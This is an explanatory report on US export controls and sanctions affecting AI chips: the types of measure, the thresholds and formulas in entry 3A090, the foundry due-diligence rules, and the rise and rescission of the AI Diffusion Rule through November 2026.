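# Export Controls and Sanctions on AI Technology: Item, Entity, Catch-All, Financial and Sectoral Measures

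## What kinds of restriction are there, and who imposes them?

Export controls require a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sanctions forbid or limit dealings with a foreign government, company or person. The United States and its allies use both to restrict foreign access to AI technology, above all China's access to the chips used to train AI models. The first broad US controls on those chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, has revised them every year since, most recently on 19 November 2026.

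### Five triggers

The measures can be sorted by what triggers them, which may be a product, a named party, a use or user, a flow of money, or a branch of a country's economy.

Item-based controls apply to products on a list. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian and dual-use exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips that meet certain technical thresholds are classified as 3A090, and computers containing them as 4A090. An exporter finds the ECCN for its product and then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. *Part 730*, BIS's introduction to the EAR, describes this as the first of four ways a licence requirement can arise.

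Entity-based controls apply to named parties. BIS may keep a list of foreign parties that it judges a threat to US national security and foreign policy, and may restrict what anyone sends them. Its main such list is the Entity List. A product that one firm in Shenzhen could buy without a licence may need one if the buyer is a listed firm in the same city.

Catch-all controls require a licence because of a product's end use or end user, even if the product is too ordinary to appear on the Commerce Control List. An air filter, for example, needs no licence for most destinations, but it may need one if the seller knows that it will go into a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Unlike the Entity List, which exporters can search by name, these controls require them to find out how the product will be used.

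Financial sanctions act on money and property. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, can "block" a foreign person. Americans must then freeze any of that person's property they hold and refuse almost all dealings with them. OFAC distinguishes this from seizure because the owner keeps title to the property and loses only its use. Other financial measures are narrower. For example, OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* includes a list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex", based partly on a June 2021 executive order about investment in their securities.

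Sectoral sanctions target a branch of an economy, such as banking or energy. Under Executive Order 13662, the Treasury Secretary identifies sectors of the Russian economy, and OFAC then names firms that operate in them. One directive, described in OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, bars dealings in new debt of specified maturities or new shares issued by named firms in Russia's financial sector. The directive does not itself prohibit other business with those firms.

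These categories overlap. Financial sanctions usually name specific targets, as the Entity List does, and the sectoral measures against Russia apply only to firms that OFAC has named. The practical difference is what they forbid. An Entity List entry restricts what people may ship to a company, but an American may still lend it money or hold its shares. If OFAC blocks the same company, Americans are barred from nearly all dealings with it.

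### How sanctions differ from export controls

Export controls are mainly meant to keep someone from getting a capability, while sanctions are mainly meant to pressure someone to change their behaviour. The European Union formally calls sanctions "restrictive measures", the heading over Article 215 in *Part Five The Union's External Action* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)* describes them as "not punitive" and as a means of changing harmful policies or activities. The EU has more than 40 such regimes. Some carry out United Nations Security Council decisions, and the EU adopts others on its own.

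Adopting EU sanctions is a political process. The member governments must first agree by consensus in the Council, as the European External Action Service's *The adoption of EU sanctions* explains. If the measure has economic or financial effects, the Council also adopts a regulation under Article 215. The EU controls exports of dual-use goods under a separate regulation, which is part of its trade policy, and national authorities issue the licences.

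The United States has a similar division between two statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the basis for BIS's controls. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, includes limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving US military superiority and promoting human rights. Because the policy includes human rights, BIS can also use an export control to express disapproval, so the contrast in purpose is only a tendency.

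Most U.S. financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Before using it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President can then regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings, bank transfers and transactions in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act also requires the President to report to Congress at least every six months, and it exempts most trade in publications, films and other "informational materials".

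ECRA, a fairly recent statute, does not require a declared emergency. Before it, the EAR depended on a 1979 statute that was not permanent, and whenever that statute lapsed, presidents used emergency powers under IEEPA to keep the regulations in force. ECRA also lets BIS issue a rule without first publishing a draft for comment, so chip controls can appear with little warning.

Congress loosely limited export controls in ECRA, which makes it US policy to use them only after full consideration of the economic impact, and only as far as necessary. Responding to comments on its October 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recorded one complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand them, so cautious firms would give up lawful sales. BIS disagreed that the controls were too complex, but simplified the chip entry anyway. Other commenters wanted more notice,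 and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. Advance notice helps both honest exporters and the buyers the rule is meant to stop, so it is hard to see how a regulator could satisfy both sides.

### The agencies

BIS and OFAC matter most for AI. BIS's jurisdiction depends on the item, while OFAC's depends on the person. BIS has jurisdiction over US-origin chips wherever they go, and over some chips made abroad. OFAC's rules apply to all US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone in the United States, and every company incorporated there, including its foreign branches. They also apply to foreigners in some cases, for instance if they cause an American to break the rules.

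The State Department controls weapons and other defence articles under the Arms Export Control Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) treats this act, ECRA and IEEPA as pillars of the export control system. State's regulations have their own list, the US Munitions List. The EAR do not apply to items that fall exclusively under State's rules. Commercial AI chips normally fall under BIS's control instead.

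The Defense Department has no comparable control list for AI chips. Its influence comes from reviewing the licence applications that BIS receives, which Defense, State and Energy officials can all examine and object to. Some recent documents call it the "Department of War", a secondary title it has used since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

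### What counts as an export

Most AI hardware is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The same server can train a customer-service chatbot or help to design a missile, and a customs officer cannot tell which by looking at it. ECRA's definition of dual-use also includes uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement. Besides dual-use goods, the EAR cover purely civilian products and some minor military ones.

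An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, also covers reexports and in-country transfers. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, such as when a data centre in Johor sells its servers to another company in Malaysia. Goods that pass through a country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination. A crate shipped through Singapore is therefore an export to China if the exporter already intends it for Shanghai.

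US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States as an export. This "deemed export" is to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing them a document or having a conversation is enough. For example, a chip designer in California who shows controlled design files to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has, under US law, exported them to China. US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical holders of deemed export licences.

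An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, which does not in itself mean that anyone needs permission to ship it. Most transactions need no application, because the item is not on the Commerce Control List, or its entry does not require a licence for that destination, or a standing permission called a licence exception applies. If none of these applies, the exporter must apply for a licence, which is BIS's permission for a described transaction and often comes with conditions. BIS publishes in advance how it will review each class of application, for example case by case or with a presumption of denial.

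OFAC uses the word "licence" a little differently than BIS does. Its general licences permit a type of transaction for anyone who meets the terms, without an application, so they are roughly like BIS's exceptions. Its specific licences are issued to a named applicant.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of the technical detail on the US list comes from lists that governments have negotiated together. They negotiate the list for dual-use electronics through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as a looser successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. About forty states take part, including the United States, most EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Russia. China, Taiwan and Malaysia do not. Participants agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, and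 share information about certain sales. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government puts the lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself. Changes to the lists need consensus, which has become very hard to reach with Russia as a participant.

### Why chips became the main object

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months, and few firms can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones; and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the lithography machines needed to print their finest features. All three are regulated by the US government or by governments that work closely with it. Servers are also harder to move across a border than data or algorithms, which can be sent in seconds, because they are heavy,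 expensive and have to go through customs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its controls by what trained models might do. In 2023 it argued that these models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also cites cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. The rule also shifts the focus from the chips themselves to the computing power they supply, which a customer can use from another continent.

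The November rule refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors and models where earlier rules used "AI". A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Only the wording changed. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "SI" means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules are exempt. An "SI chip" in a BIS document is therefore an AI chip, and the term does not imply that machines surpass human beings. Both terms are in use, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

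### An invented sale

Suppose a US firm sells AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents computing power on them to a company headquartered in China. The chips never enter China. A lawyer advising the US firm would want to know at least the following.

1. Which chips are in the servers, and do they fall under 3A090 or 4A090?
2. Does a shipment to Malaysia need a licence, and does the answer depend on where the data centre's parent company has its headquarters?
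3. Where were the servers made? If they go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, does US law still apply?
4. Is the data centre, its Chinese customer or any middleman on the Entity List? If not, does a listed company own one of them? Timing may matter here, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) puts off until 10 January 2027 a rule that extends such controls to affiliates of certain listed parties.
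5. What does the US firm know about the rental, and what should it have asked?
6. Does renting out computing power count as an export at all, and do the amount of it and the customer's purpose make a difference?
7. If the data centre signs up the Chinese customer a year after delivery, who needs permission then?
8. Suppose the customer trains a model on the servers and downloads the result to China. Has anyone exported anything?
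9. Has OFAC blocked any of the parties, or the owners of any of them, or does a sectoral measure restrict the financing?
10. What do Malaysia's own laws require, and those of any other country the servers pass through?
11. If the sale does need a US licence, how likely is BIS to grant it, and on what conditions?

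## How does an AI chip come to be on the control list?

The Commerce Control List describes products by their technical characteristics, not by brand, so no entry mentions Nvidia or its H100 chip. BIS writes a description, usually with numerical limits, and each exporter works out whether its own product fits. Since 2022, BIS has more than once brought chips under control by changing these limits, and companies have more than once redesigned chips to escape control.

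### Reading an entry

In the code 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). Computers are category 4, and telecommunications and information security are category 5. The A means finished equipment and components, while B is for production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology such as design files. The last three digits distinguish entries. The first of these digits usually reflects the reason for the control, with 0 for national security and 9 for lighter controls, but 3A090 does not follow this pattern. A letter after the code, as in 3A090.a, marks a paragraph within the entry.

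Each entry then gives its reasons for control, which in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text, include national security, regional stability, crime control and anti-terrorism. Each reason normally points to a column in BIS's Country Chart, where a mark beside a country's name means that the exporter needs a licence. The reasons can differ within one entry. For example, BIS controls shotguns for national security only if their barrels are under 18 inches. The reasons for 3A090 are regional stability and anti-terrorism. The entry and a section it cites, rather than the chart, set out which destinations the regional stability control covers.

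Products subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. They include paintball guns, muzzle-loading antiques and most consumer goods.

### Who writes the entries

Many entries begin in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A participating government proposes a change, technical experts from the other governments negotiate the wording, and the annual plenary meeting decides on it. BIS then updates its own list. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017), issued that August, revised entries controlled for national security reasons in every category of the list. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) implemented the next year's decisions in October 2018. The process is slow, but a German or Japanese exporter ends up with much the same technical description as an American one.

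The United States can also add an entry alone, as it did with 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafts such entries with the other departments that review licences, and it can consult its Technical Advisory Committees, which include specialists from industry. BIS said that it had consulted these committees before the October 2022 rule and worked with them "extensively" afterwards to revise the limits in 3A090. It published the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. One commenter complained that BIS used to ask industry before publishing. BIS replied that most of its older rules had also appeared as final or interim final rules.

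When only one country controls a product, buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the October 2022 rule kept out of China. BIS said it shared the general concern about unilateral controls. The risk was smaller than usual for the most advanced chips in 2022, because almost every factory that could make them relied on American tools or software.

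### The first test, October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090, which covered chips that met two conditions. First, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary working memory, at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

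The second condition matters because chips training a large model together must keep exchanging intermediate results, and a chip with a slow connection is idle part of the time. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip when BIS was preparing the rule, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. Its successor, the H100, easily exceeded both limits.

A chip was controlled under 3A090 only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change its chips to fail only one. For the Chinese market it made the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, an H100 with its connection slowed from 900 to 400. Both were as fast as the original chips at the calculations used in AI training, and Chinese companies could buy them without a 3A090 licence.

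BIS later wrote that it had learned of chips that the entry did not cover but that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The replacement uses two quantities. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

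A MAC is a multiply-accumulate, the operation D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work in training a model. MacTOPS is how many trillion MACs a chip can do each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a data sheet usually includes the 2 already, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

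The other quantity relates that speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers have used at advanced nodes for about a decade. BIS also uses performance density because, if it limited only TPP, a company could split a powerful design into several smaller, weaker chips, each under the limit, and the buyer could reconnect them.

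BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a February 2025 correction, contains the full text of the entry. The entry sets the following thresholds.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
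| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

These thresholds appear to still be in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, lists no changes to them.

### Working the sums

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the chip's die measures 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. The chip meets both tests in 3A090.a, either of which is enough to place it under that paragraph.

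Nvidia's headline figure for the fastest version of the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but this assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. TPP uses the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, about 989 trillion. That gives a TPP of 15,824 and, on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4 per square millimetre. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP and density are the same.

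| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Connection (GB/s) | Caught in October 2022? | Current paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | No | None |
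| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | 3A090.a |

(The H20 and H200 came out after the first test had gone, so their answers in the sixth column are hypothetical.)

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, and this time it cut the calculating speed. The H20's reported speed is 148 trillion operations a second, about 15 percent of the H100's, and its TPP is 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. But a chip with a TPP over 1,600 still falls under 3A090.b if its performance density is 3.2 or more, so a chip as fast as the H20 also needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres to stay off the list. The H20 meets this condition because Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and switched much of it off, and the formula counts the disabled area.

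Nvidia restored the fast connection, which BIS no longer measured, and gave the H20 more memory than the original H100, with higher bandwidth. The better memory matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users, because the chip must keep reading the model from memory as it produces each word, and the processor often waits for data. An H20 is therefore a poor substitute for an H100 in training, but a much better one for running a model.

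BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia, without changing the thresholds. It has since used memory bandwidth as a criterion alongside TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200.

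### Gaming cards, servers and weaker chips

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is under 4,800. At 4,800 or more, it stays on the list, although a licence exception may apply. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Most AI chips cross borders inside servers, which normally fall under 4A090. Some servers fall under a different code because they also have another listed function, such as encryption. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, so that the chip controls apply to these products whatever their main code. If the chip controls don't cover a chip because it is a gaming chip under the limit, they don't cover a computer that contains it either.

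ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower tier, 3A991.p, added in October 2022 for chips that other entries do not cover. A chip could qualify by reaching 8 trillion operations per second, a speed that many phones reach. BIS controls this tier far more lightly than 3A090.

### Memory and chipmaking equipment

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. Every chip in the table above uses it. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor needs it too, and in December 2024 BIS put the memory itself on the list, through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new paragraph, 3A090.c, has its own formula:

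Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack, in square millimetres

The paragraph covers memory with a density greater than 2. A typical stack of HBM3, a recent generation, transfers 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, for a density of about 7.4. A chip of GDDR6, the memory in many gaming cards, has a density of about 0.4. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports BIS's view that all HBM then in production was over the limit. Memory over the limit is covered whether or not it follows the industry's official HBM standard.

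Exports of this memory need a licence for Macau and for the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The paragraph does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the combined product's main function is processing. A company therefore needed a licence under this entry to send HBM alone to China, but not to send an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

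BIS lists the machines that make chips in a similar way, under codes with a B. The October 2022 rule added an entry for certain chipmaking equipment, and BIS revised it a year later in a rule published alongside the new chip test. The December 2024 rule added more equipment and clarified how the controls apply to software keys, which unlock programs such as chip design tools. The equipment entries describe what a machine can do, such as how precisely a lithography machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next. A Chinese factory with the right equipment could make its own AI chips and would not need Nvidia's. The United States cannot prevent this alone, because doing so also depends on Dutch controls over ASML's lithography machines.

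### The foundry presumption

An exporter can apply any of these formulas only if it knows how fast the chip is. A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, often does not know. Its contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even an engineer who has the file can find it hard to judge the finished chip's performance. Another company may also package one or more dies into the finished product.

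In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its speed. The sign was that the product had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 test. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

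The best-known case involved TSMC and Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, chips TSMC made for Sophgo turned out to be AI processors for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which is on the Entity List. In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

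BIS responded by shifting the burden of proof. Its January rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it corrected the next month, requires a foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The presumption does not apply to anyone else who ships the chip. Advanced logic chips are those made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* points out that without the data-centre part of the presumption, many slower chips would be exempt.

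As BIS first wrote the rule, a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- A trusted designer states the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that they are below 3A090.a. The designer may be "approved", which means that a US government committee has put it on a list. It may instead be "authorized", a temporary status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied and partner countries and no parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
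- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the final product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text of February 2025 gives no figure for 2028.) A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If that maximum is 100 million, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion. A company whose chip is close to the limit may use design software to get a more exact count. The foundry cannot rely on the customer's statement alone unless the customer is a trusted designer.

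Foundries can check a chip's transistor count much more easily than its speed, but the count is only a rough substitute. An A100 made at one third of its size would have a TPP of 1,664 and a performance density of 6.04, so it would fall under 3A090.a. But it would have only about 18 billion transistors, far below the limit. A dishonest designer could therefore leave the foundry to certify the count instead of classifying the chip correctly.

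### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule addresses this weakness by closing the routes based on transistor counts to any designer that is located in certain countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, lists these as the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus five others: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers there have only the trusted-designer route. "Authorized" status requires headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, which do not include any of those five. A company based in Singapore would therefore need BIS's approval, unless it could find a foundry willing to treat its chip as a 3A090.a item.

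According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces below the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly says the change lets the US government oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The change also burdens honest firms. Small designers without approved status had relied on the transistor routes, and the six Korean companies among the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, may lose some of this business.

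There had been doubt about whether the presumption was in force. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that a May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether foundries such as TSMC still had to carry out these checks on designers outside China. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had said it would not enforce the foundry rule. The May announcement was about the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate January 2025 rule for licensing AI chips worldwide. The confusion is understandable because the presumption relied on that rule's worldwide licence requirement. BIS continued to treat the foundry rule as law. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved one of the foundry rule's deadlines from 13 April to 31 December. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180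 days after applying.

### Redesign and ageing

A chip designer can see from a numerical limit exactly what to change, and Nvidia twice produced a chip for China that fell just outside the entry. Limits also become outdated as computing changes. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes an early example. The old formula for controlled computers counted operations on short numbers, which cheap, ordinary processors had come to perform in large quantities for sound and video, so the formula overstated some machines' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. BIS replaced it with one that counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Short numbers later became the basis of AI training, and in 2022 BIS needed a new entry that counted them again.

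The main argument for fixed limits is that people can apply them. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet in a minute, and a prosecutor can check the result. If BIS controlled "chips useful for training advanced AI", every sales department would have to decide for itself which chips qualified. Foundries had asked for more precise guidance, and BIS presented the transistor counts as "objective, bright-line rules".

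A redesign also undermines the controls less if the new chip is much worse. The A800 lost a third of its connection speed but none of its calculating speed, so the first test did little to limit it. The H20 lost about 85 percent of its calculating speed, which seriously handicaps it in training. This was not a complete success, however, because the H20 remained strong at running models, and that was valuable enough for BIS to restrict it later.

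As the best chips improve, a fixed threshold becomes stricter without any new rule, because a buyer who must stay under a TPP of 4,800 falls further behind. The A100 was only 4 percent over that limit, while the H200 has more than three times the limit. Ordinary products also improve, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, already exceeds a limit meant for data centres. BIS planned for this with the transistor counts, which rise on set dates, but the thresholds in 3A090 change only when BIS writes another rule.

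## Which countries and companies need a licence for AI chips, and when is it granted?

An exporter can send a listed AI chip to many countries without a licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on where it is going and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. If it does, the chance of approval depends on how powerful the chip is and, for China, on a long set of conditions that BIS added in January 2026.

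### Country groups, exceptions and review policies

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A is for partners. Its subgroups include A:1, which is based on participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and A:5, whose members qualify for some of the most generous licence exceptions. Group D is for countries of concern, including those that raise concerns about missile technology (D:4) or are under a US arms embargo (D:5). The basic licence requirement for advanced AI chips applies to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6.

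Country groups also affect which licence exceptions an exporter can use. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, gives the example of a company showing a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at a trade fair in the Emirates. The company could not use the exception for temporary exports while the Emirates were in group D:4. The exception became available when BIS removed the country from D:4, but the drone stayed on the control list, so a company that could not meet the exception's terms still needed a licence.

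Few licence exceptions cover AI chips. In October 2023, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for certain gaming cards and weaker data-centre chips. The exporter notifies BIS 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS can respond by requiring a licence application.

For everything else, the review policy indicates how likely approval is. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Case-by-case review carries neither that presumption nor a promise of approval. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance. A presumption of denial therefore prevents many sales that never appear in the refusal statistics.

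### Headquarters and parent companies

If the licence requirement depended only on destination, a Chinese company could avoid it by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have therefore also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns exporters that they can't rely on the buyer's location alone.

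The licence requirement depends on where a company is run from, not on its investors' nationality, so a firm with Chinese shareholders and a genuine head office in Singapore may fall outside it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, greatly expanded the controls in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export the most capable chips to any country, and used exceptions and quotas to sort countries into three tiers. It also added a control on the weights of certain AI models.

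The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier, including China and Russia, remained largely shut out. More than 120 countries were in between, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

Each of these middle-tier countries had a quota of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the quota. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build outside the quotas. An American company with that status had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

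The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Industry and foreign governments objected. The rule put Switzerland in the middle tier, and it divided the European Union's single market by putting Poland in the middle tier and Germany in the top one. American companies feared losing customers to foreign suppliers. Gayed says the quotas pushed allied governments towards non-American hardware, but he gives no figures and the quotas never took effect, so his claim is better read as a prediction of what they would have done.

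On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters had to work out which parts still mattered.

### How an old requirement came into doubt

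Before the AI Diffusion Rule, the headquarters requirement was a separate control in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end uses and end users. For the chips in 3A090.a and computers containing them, the rule moved it into section 742.6, as part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a lawyer could reasonably ask whether the headquarters requirement still applied.

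The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the headquarters requirement had applied throughout. The policy of non-enforcement had never covered the requirement because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms may have used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, without licences. It also relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Eighteen months is roughly the time since the AI Diffusion Rule came out, but BIS dropped enforcement only in May 2025, so any confusion from that announcement lasted about a year. BIS's January 2026 rule also supports the officials,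 because its presumption of denial for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, wherever they are located, would have made little sense if BIS thought those companies no longer needed licences. The officials therefore seem to be right about the law, but this does not establish what exporters actually shipped during that year.

Under the guidance, data centres that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice" if they were "bona fide operators" whose other activities complied with the EAR. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. An operator in Malaysia with a Chinese parent could therefore keep its servers running, but without knowing for how long.

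### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. According to Gayed, it also removed the exceptions for top-tier countries and small orders, and the special status for data centres.

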